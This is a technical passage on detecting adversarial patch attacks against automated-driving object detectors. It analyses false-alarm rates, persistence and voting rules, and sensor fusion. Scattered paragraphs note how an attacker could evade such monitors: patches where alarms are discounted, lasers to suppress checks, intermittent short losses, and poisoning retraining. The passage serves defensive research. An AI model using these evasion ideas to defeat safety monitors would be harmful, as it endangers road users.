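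BDD100K is more varied. About 62 percent of its videos show city streets, 25 percent highways and 12 percent residential areas. About 40 percent were filmed at night, probably a larger share than in ordinary driving. Yu and colleagues collected the videos from drivers in populous parts of the United States, including New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, so the dataset probably includes few long rural roads.

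This selection probably makes the estimate for PercepGuard too high, because city streets contain more objects. But detection isn't necessarily more accurate outside the city. Yu and colleagues trained a detector on a random mix of images and found an average precision of 28.7 percent on city images and 26.6 percent elsewhere. The gap between day (29.5 percent) and the darker hours (26.0 percent) was larger. A country road at night could therefore have fewer objects but more borderline detections among them, and a monitor like PRBI might do worse there than in a crowded street.

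A developer could correct for the mix by measuring the false alarm rate on each kind of road and weighting the rates by driving time. Suppose a monitor raises 450 false alarms an hour on city streets, 100 on highways and 250 in residential areas. BDD100K's mix would give an average of about 335 an hour. A commuter who spends 60 percent of driving time on highways and divides the rest equally between the other two would get 200. The adjustment requires enough data from each kind of road, and the 3/*T* bound applies to each one separately.

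It also can't correct for conditions the recordings lack. Man and colleagues advise against training PercepGuard on BDD100K's American roads and then using it in the United Kingdom, although they expect some further training on local data would be enough. At the 17 percent false positive rate of their simulator-trained version, BDD100K traffic would produce about 1,240 false alarms an hour.

Averages also hide differences between trips. A monitor that raises no alarms for 99 hours and 100 alarms during one hour of driving into a low sun averages one alarm an hour, but its owner would probably say it fails in low sun. A collection of 20-second clips might contain none of that hour or a misleadingly large part of it.

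### How many alarms would be real

Even one false alarm an hour would make almost every alarm false, because attacks are so rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time, for both sick and healthy people. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the disease. Out of a million people, 99 of the 100 who are ill test positive, but so do about 10,000 who are healthy, so a person who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

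For alarms, with *I* for an intrusion and *A* for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives

P(*I*|*A*) = P(*I*) · P(*A*|*I*) / [P(*I*) · P(*A*|*I*) + P(not *I*) · P(*A*|not *I*)].

Axelsson applied this to a small computer network with a million log entries and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten entries. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag no more than one entry in 100,000 if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. Detecting 70 percent of intrusions rather than all lowered the share of real alarms only from 66 to 58 percent.

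The calculation is simpler with hourly rates. If attacks occur *r* times an hour, the monitor detects a share *d* of them, and it raises *λ* false alarms an hour, the share of alarms that are real is

*r* · *d* / (*r* · *d* + *λ*).

Nobody knows how often attackers will target automated cars. The table assumes one attack in 10,000 hours of driving and near-perfect detection.

| False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
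|---|---|
| 365 an hour | 1 in 3.65 million |
| 1 an hour | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 hours | 1 in 101 |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 2 |

This may not show up at all in laboratory tests. If a test has equal numbers of clean and attacked tracks, a monitor that detects 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean tracks would be correct in about 95 percent of its alarms. On the road, at the attack rate assumed above, there would be about 73 million clean tracks for each attacked one.

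Detecting more attacks raises the share of alarms that are real only slightly. PercepGuard detected about 86 percent of attacks by attackers who knew about it and used large patches, and adding information about the car's speed raised this to 99 percent. That would increase real alarms by about 16 percent. Halving the false alarms would roughly double the share of alarms that are real.

The attack rate varies by location, which a fleet of cars could use to help identify attacks. A hostile patch on a road sign exposes every passing car to the same attack, so repeated alarms at one sign are better evidence of an attack than a single alarm. But natural conditions at a location, such as a bend that faces the evening sun or a hedge that hides pedestrians until the last moment, could also trigger the same monitor in one car after another.

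### What rate people would tolerate

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a computer security officer can tolerate, so he turned to research on power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators have completely lost faith in a warning device by the time half its alarms are false. Even to keep false alarms below half of all alarms at the assumed attack rate, a car monitor would need to raise fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 hours. Confirming such a rate would take 30,000 hours of benign driving without an alarm, about 27 times the length of BDD100K.

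Urbina and colleagues accepted a much higher rate for a water tank in a small treatment plant, an average of one false alarm every 170 minutes, because that setting prevented an undetected attacker from making the tank overflow. Their test without attacks lasted eight hours, so the average comes from only about three false alarms, and the true value could be from about 55 minutes to 13 hours. PercepGuard's estimated 365 false alarms an hour would have to fall by a factor of about 1,000 to match that 170-minute average.

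The number of people available to check alarms sets another limit. If an operator has 10,000 cars that each drive an hour a day, one false alarm per car per hour would send its staff 10,000 false alarms a day. Axelsson's example assumes a ceiling of 100 a day for a site with one security officer. To stay within that ceiling, the fleet could have no more than one false alarm per 100 hours of driving. About one of the 101 alarms each day would then be a real attack. Axelsson thought that at a similar share, around 2 percent, nobody would still care when the alarm went off.

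More false alarms would be acceptable if the automatic response were mild. Man and colleagues recommend that PercepGuard report an anomaly to the car's planning software instead of instructing it to ignore the object. The planner could then leave more distance or rely more on lidar for a few seconds, which a passenger might not notice even several times an hour. But with emergency braking, a single false alarm can cause a rear-end collision.

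A high false alarm rate can also help an attacker. Axelsson cites old advice to defeat burglar alarms by breaking in while a site is operating normally, when the guards are used to false alarms and so respond less carefully. An attacker who knew which conditions made a car's monitor unreliable could similarly place an adversarial patch on a crowded street, where the staff or the software already discounted the warnings.

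## Waiting for persistence, and other ways to suppress flicker alarms

Many natural detection losses last only a frame or two, so a monitor can avoid a large share of its false alarms by waiting. A persistence rule raises an alarm only after *k* consecutive inconsistent frames. With *k* = 1, both losses in the ten-frame example at the start would cause an alarm, and with *k* = 4 neither would. The rule also delays true alarms, which come *k*/*f* seconds after the attack begins, where *f* is the number of frames per second.

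Ignoring the shortest losses is also defensible on safety grounds. According to *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023), a test of driving perception may leave a single missed frame uncounted if the miss is provably irrelevant to the driving task. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies these one-frame losses, in which the object scores at least 0.5 in the frames before and after, and a rule with *k* = 2 would ignore them all.

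### How long the wait has to be

Suppose a detector misses a visible object in a share *q* of frames, and each miss is independent of the last. A run of at least *k* misses starts when *k* missed frames follow a detected one, which has a probability of (1 − *q*) · *q*ᵏ. The object therefore causes

3,600 · *f* · (1 − *q*) · *q*ᵏ

false alarms an hour. With *f* = 10, *q* = 0.05 and *k* = 3, that is about 4.3. Waiting for one more frame would cut it to 0.2.

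But misses aren't independent. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) argues that detections at nearby moments are highly correlated, because they depend mostly on properties of the object and its surroundings that persist from frame to frame. In one KITTI sequence, the paper's lidar detector lost a car ahead for three timesteps in a row, probably because the car was far away and its dark surface absorbed the laser light.

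To include this, let *r* be the probability that another miss follows a miss. A share *q* · (1 − *r*) of all frames are then the last frame of a miss run. Each run has exactly one last frame, and a share *r*ᵏ⁻¹ of runs reach *k* frames, so the hourly number of false alarms per object is

3,600 · *f* · *q* · (1 − *r*) · *r*ᵏ⁻¹.

With *r* = 0.7 and the other values unchanged, this gives about 265 false alarms an hour instead of 4.3. The table shows how the false alarm rate falls with longer waits.

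| *k* | Delay | Independent misses | *r* = 0.525 | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 1,710 | 855 | 540 | 180 |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 4.3 | 236 | 265 | 146 |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 0.01 | 65 | 130 | 118 |
| 10 | 1.0 s | under 0.01 | 2.6 | 22 | 70 |
| 19 | 1.9 s | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.9 | 27 |

To get below one false alarm an hour, the monitor needs *k* = 4 if misses are independent, *k* = 19 (1.9 seconds) if *r* is 0.7, and *k* = 51 (5.1 seconds) if *r* is 0.9. These figures are for one object. With ten such objects in view, about the average in BDD100K, the wait at *r* = 0.7 rises from 19 to 26 frames.

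The value of 0.525 comes from a worked example by Motro and Ghosh, in which an object is detectable 95 percent of the time and any departure from that average halves at each timestep. In their example, after three misses in a row, a tracker that assumes independent errors lowers its probability that the object still exists from 0.999 to 0.11, while one that allows for correlation lowers it only to 0.875. A monitor that assumed independence would make the same mistake and treat an ordinary three-frame loss as strong evidence that something was wrong.

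The values of *q* and *r* here are illustrative. A developer could estimate them by running the car's own detector on labelled recordings and measuring the share of visible objects it misses per frame (*q*) and the share of those misses that continue into the next frame (*r*). The value of *r* depends on the frame rate, because frames closer together in time are more alike. If misses lasted the same number of seconds at both rates, *r* = 0.7 at 10 frames a second would become about 0.89 at 30. The monitor would then need 55 frames instead of 19, but that is still about 1.8 seconds, so it makes more sense to set the wait in seconds than in frames.

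Published stability scores help only if the miss rate is also known. In this model, the fragment error of Zhang and Wang, which counts status changes per step, averages 2*q*(1 − *r*), because every miss run has a start and an end. The steadiest detector that Tung and colleagues tested changed status on 2.9 percent of steps. If it missed 5 percent of objects, *r* would be 0.71, and a monitor running at 10 frames a second would need to wait 2.0 seconds to get below one alarm an hour. If it missed 20 percent, with the same number of miss runs, *r* would be 0.93 and the wait would be 8.5 seconds.

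A single value of *r* also underestimates how often long runs occur when easy and hard objects are mixed, as in the earlier example with two exponential distributions. Counting the runs in the recordings that outlast a proposed wait is safer than extrapolating from short runs.

### Voting and running totals

A consecutive-frame rule restarts its count whenever the object reappears. If a patch hid a pedestrian in two frames out of three, a rule with *k* = 3 would never raise an alarm. A *k*-of-*n* rule avoids this problem by raising an alarm when at least *k* of the last *n* frames are inconsistent.

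*Hardware faults that matter* (2022) uses such a rule, 10 frames out of 15, to decide whether a detection error caused by faulty computer hardware is persistent. The 15-frame window was chosen to match a critical reaction time of about half a second at 30 frames a second. The rule works on pixels instead of boxes, and it searches within 50 pixels of an earlier error, so an error that moves across the image still counts as one.

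If misses are independent, a 3-of-5 voting rule in the example with *q* = 0.05 would raise 23 false alarms an hour, compared with 4.3 for a rule that requires three consecutive misses. If misses cluster, with *r* = 0.7, the rates are almost equal, at 263 and 265. Most alarms then come from unbroken runs that trigger either rule, and voting sometimes merges two neighbouring runs into one alarm. Voting can therefore catch more intermittent attacks with about the same number of alarms, although each alarm lasts longer. It would still miss an attack that hides the object in no more than two of any five consecutive frames.

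Voting can also correct the perception output instead of raising an alarm. Joshi and colleagues combine the results of 5 or 7 successive frames and give more weight to sharp, high-contrast ones. Adding this step to their other defenses reduced the share of successful attacks from 23.6 to 18.2 percent. But their windows cover only about 0.2 seconds, while they recommend a window longer than the average disturbance, which they put at 2.8 seconds. The result therefore provides little evidence of how well voting works against long disturbances.

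A cumulative-sum test keeps a running total for each object instead of a fixed window:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *b*).

Here *x*ₜ is 1 if the detector misses the object in frame *t* and 0 if it finds it, and *b* is an allowance for normal misses. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit. With *b* = 0.3 and a limit of 2, three misses in a row trigger an alarm. With a repeating pattern of two misses and one detection, the total goes from 0.7 to 1.4, 1.1, 1.8 and 2.5, so the alarm comes at the fifth frame.

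Any object that the detector misses in more than 30 percent of frames would eventually trigger this test. One of the borderline objects in the earlier threshold table has a miss rate of 31 percent, so it would trigger the test without any attack. Raising *b* would remove alarms about such objects, but the test would then also miss attacks that suppress an object only part of the time.

Correlation also affects a refined version of the test, which weights each frame by how much more likely it is during an attack than in benign driving. Suppose an attack hides an object in 95 percent of frames. If natural misses were independent with *q* = 0.05, each miss would multiply the odds of an attack by 19, and three would multiply them by almost 7,000. With *r* = 0.7, the first miss multiplies the odds by about 60, because a miss rarely follows a detection, but each further miss multiplies them by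 only 0.95/0.7, or 1.36. Three misses then multiply the odds by about 110, and 11 misses are needed to multiply them by 1,000.

### Matching the wait to the tracker

In the earlier version of the weighted-average-precision detector, Li and Velipasalar count an attack as effective only if it lasts longer than the tracker's reserved age, the number of frames the tracker keeps an unmatched track for. This removes alarms about losses that the tracker bridges, but it may not remove enough. If the tracker keeps tracks for five frames and the monitor raises an alarm at the sixth miss, the example with *r* = 0.7 still gives 91 false alarms an hour.

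Such a monitor misses attacks shorter than the reserved age, and these aren't always harmless. While the detector misses a car, the tracker's box is only a prediction. In the earlier braking example, that prediction was wrong by 0.4 metres after half a second and by 6 metres after two seconds. A tracker's long memory is therefore a poor reason to wait longer before raising an alarm.

A wait long enough to suppress flicker can also be too long to prevent an accident. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker loses the vehicle after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash. A monitor that waited for 19 frames would raise its alarm after the collision. With the *q* and *r* used above, an alarm at the ninth miss would produce 31 false alarms an hour for each object, and even an alarm at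 the thirteenth, one frame before the crash, would produce 7.5. These frame counts apply to one scenario, and a slower car would have more time.

Albireo, the 2026 system by Taherin and colleagues, stops filling in predicted boxes much sooner, after two missed inferences in a row, and fills them in only if the object's last real detection had a confidence of at least 0.5. In pilot tests, limits of 5 or 8 frames reduced accuracy because stale boxes stayed in the output, though Taherin and colleagues give no figures for the drop. At their video's 5 frames a second, the two-frame limit is 0.4 seconds, and the rejected limits were 1 and 1.6 seconds. They suggest that the limit could vary with an object's class, size, motion and confidence history.

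For a monitor attached to the output, this bridging has the same effect as *k* = 3, because it hides losses of one or two frames. Every real detection also resets the count, so an attack that caused repeated short losses would leave the object continuously in the output, and the monitor would miss the attack. The bridging is probably good for the car's driving, since the predictions are short. To keep evidence of the losses, the monitor could count how often the software fills in a box for each object.

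### Different rules for distant, hidden and dazzled objects

A monitor that uses the same wait for every object has to wait long enough for the ones detected least reliably. Suppose eight near objects are in view, with *q* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.5, and two distant ones, with *q* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.8. At 10 frames a second, a common wait would have to be 3.7 seconds to keep the total below one false alarm an hour. With separate waits, the monitor could stay below that limit by waiting 1.3 seconds for near objects and 4.0 seconds for distant ones. It would then react to an attack on a nearby pedestrian almost three times as fast, and to an attack on a distant one only 0.3 seconds later.

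The longer wait makes attacks on distant objects harder to notice in time. A car moving at 15 metres per second covers 60 metres in 4 seconds, so it could reach a stationary object 60 metres away before the alarm. The wait would have to shorten as the object came closer. Li and Velipasalar give small boxes less weight, which works like a looser threshold for distant objects, so an attack on a distant pedestrian also counts for less than one on a nearby truck.

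For occlusion, a monitor needs a map of the areas the sensor can't see. Motro and Ghosh divide the ground into 3-metre squares and use the lidar returns to work out which are hidden. A monitor with such a map could suspend its check when a track enters a hidden square, and accept a new track that comes out on the other side. This would remove many alarms about objects that pass behind trucks, but an attack at the edge of a hidden area would be harder to recognize. If the map came from camera detections, a printed patch might make the detector report a truck that isn't there, and the monitor would then treat a real object's disappearance as occlusion. The patch shouldn't change a map based on lidar.

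Some evidence suggests that handling occlusion explicitly leaves fewer unexplained misses. On ten KITTI sequences with 281 vehicles, allowing for correlated misses raised the tracker's accuracy score (MOTA) from 73.4 to 74.7 with a lightweight detector, but only from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong one. Motro and Ghosh suggest that the strong detector had few unexpected misses left, partly because the tracker already accounted for occlusion. MOTA is a weak test of this because it doesn't count runs of misses.

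Glare is a harder case because an attacker can create it. Joshi and colleagues report that accuracy falls when more than a quarter of a sign's area is saturated (at maximum pixel brightness). A monitor could suspend checks on any object above that level, which would remove many alarms when the sun is low. But an attacker could then switch off the checks by pointing a laser or a bright lamp at the camera. A longer wait is less drastic but may not be enough. If disturbances last 2.8 seconds on average and their durations are exponentially distributed, 37 percent would outlast a wait of 2.8 seconds.

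### Confirmation by a second sensor

A second sensor can show whether an object has really gone. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) projected lidar boxes onto nuScenes camera images and flagged every vehicle that had a lidar box but no overlapping camera box. They checked 50 randomly chosen flags by hand and found that at least one of the detectors had made a mistake in 98 percent of them.

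A monitor that uses this comparison raises no alarm when a car passes behind a truck and both sensors lose it. It still raises one when the camera detector alone loses a visible car, as in ordinary camera flicker. The 98 percent therefore measures how reliably the check finds errors, and in an attack monitor nearly all of those errors would cause false alarms.

The alternative is to raise an alarm only when the camera and lidar both lose an object without an explanation. If their misses were independent, each with *q* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.7, both would miss the same object for at least three frames about 11 times an hour, compared with 265 for either sensor alone. The actual reduction would be smaller, because distance and occlusion affect both sensors. If a patch deceived only the camera, the car might still avoid the object because the lidar would detect it, but this rule would not raise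 an alarm about the attack.

A car with two side-by-side cameras could instead raise an alarm only when both lose the object. *Failing to Learn* (2017) reports that detectors often find an object in one image of a stereo pair and miss it in the other, even though the images look almost the same. Some of these misses probably come from sensor noise and scores close to the threshold. If so, this rule would prevent the false alarms they cause, while a patch on the object would usually appear in both images and could still cause an alarm. But interference with only one camera would be harder to notice.

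### How long attacks last

Waiting works best if attacks last much longer than flicker. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested patches on three vision-language models, which describe a camera image in words and recommend a driving action. They put the patches on a bus shelter near a crosswalk and on a highway billboard in the CARLA simulator. The longest unbroken run of unsafe recommendations averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, depending on model and scenario.

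Those frames were half a second apart, so the failures lasted about 3 to 4 seconds, or 30 to 40 frames at 10 frames a second. With *q* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.7, a natural miss run of 3.1 seconds would occur about once in 80 hours for each object, so duration would distinguish these failures from natural misses well. With *r* = 0.9, such a run would occur almost eight times an hour. The comparison is rough because the models produce recommendations instead of boxes and may have recovered briefly between the sampled frames.

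Fernandez and colleagues conclude that rules requiring agreement over 3 to 5 frames would fail against these attacks. That is true of voting that corrects the output, since most of the votes would be wrong. But a long failure helps a rule that raises an alarm, provided the alarm comes early enough. In the crosswalk test, the car drove at 30 kilometres an hour and the attack worked best from 25 to 10 metres away. If the failure began at 25 metres, an alarm after 1.9 seconds would come with about 9 metres left.

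A persistence rule also needs an earlier detection to compare with. If a patch hides a pedestrian from the moment they come into view, there is no track to lose, so the count never starts.

If an attack lasts no longer than natural miss runs, no rule based on duration alone can tell them apart.

### Flicker as a fault report

Several researchers use the same signal to find faults in the detector, without trying to determine whether anyone caused them. Kang and colleagues do this with model assertions, short pieces of code that flag outputs that are probably wrong. Their "flicker" assertion allows an object to change between present and absent at most once within *T* seconds. An object that appears, disappears and appears again within that time violates it.

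They ran the assertion on night-time video from a fixed street camera, using the SSD detector, and inspected 50 randomly chosen violations. The detector had made an error in 96 percent of them, and the software that linked boxes between frames had made one in the rest. With a sample of 50, the true share of detector errors could be from about 86 to more than 99 percent. They didn't use the assertion on nuScenes because its two labelled frames a second were too few.

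The most confident errors that the video assertions found ranked around the 94th percentile of all boxes by confidence. A missing box has no score, so the confidence of a flicker error is the average for the surrounding detections. A monitor that ignored only low-confidence objects would therefore still raise some flicker alarms.

*Failing to Learn* applies the idea to driving video. A tracker estimates where objects from earlier frames should be now, and comparing depth between the two stereo images shows where an object found in one should appear in the other. If the detector reports nothing at the expected place, a trained classifier decides whether the detector made an error. The classifier helps because the tracker can also be wrong, for example when the object has left.

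A fault report needs no fast response, so a false one does little harm. Fault reports can also help improve the detector. Kang and colleagues retrained SSD on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker assertion, using automatically corrected boxes instead of human labels. Average precision on the street video rose from 34.4 to 49.9 percent. The gain is large, but it started from a low baseline and comes from a single camera's view, and average precision doesn't measure how much flicker remained.

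A car could use the flicker assertion to log short losses for later analysis and a persistence rule to raise alarms for long ones. In the example with *r* = 0.7 and *k* = 19, about 539 of the 540 miss runs an hour would go to the log. A brief attack would go there too, but analysts could still find it if many cars logged losses at the same billboard. Automatic retraining on the log would need some care, because if an attacker created a fake car that flickered, the software might treat the gaps as misses and train the detector to report the fake car more steadily.
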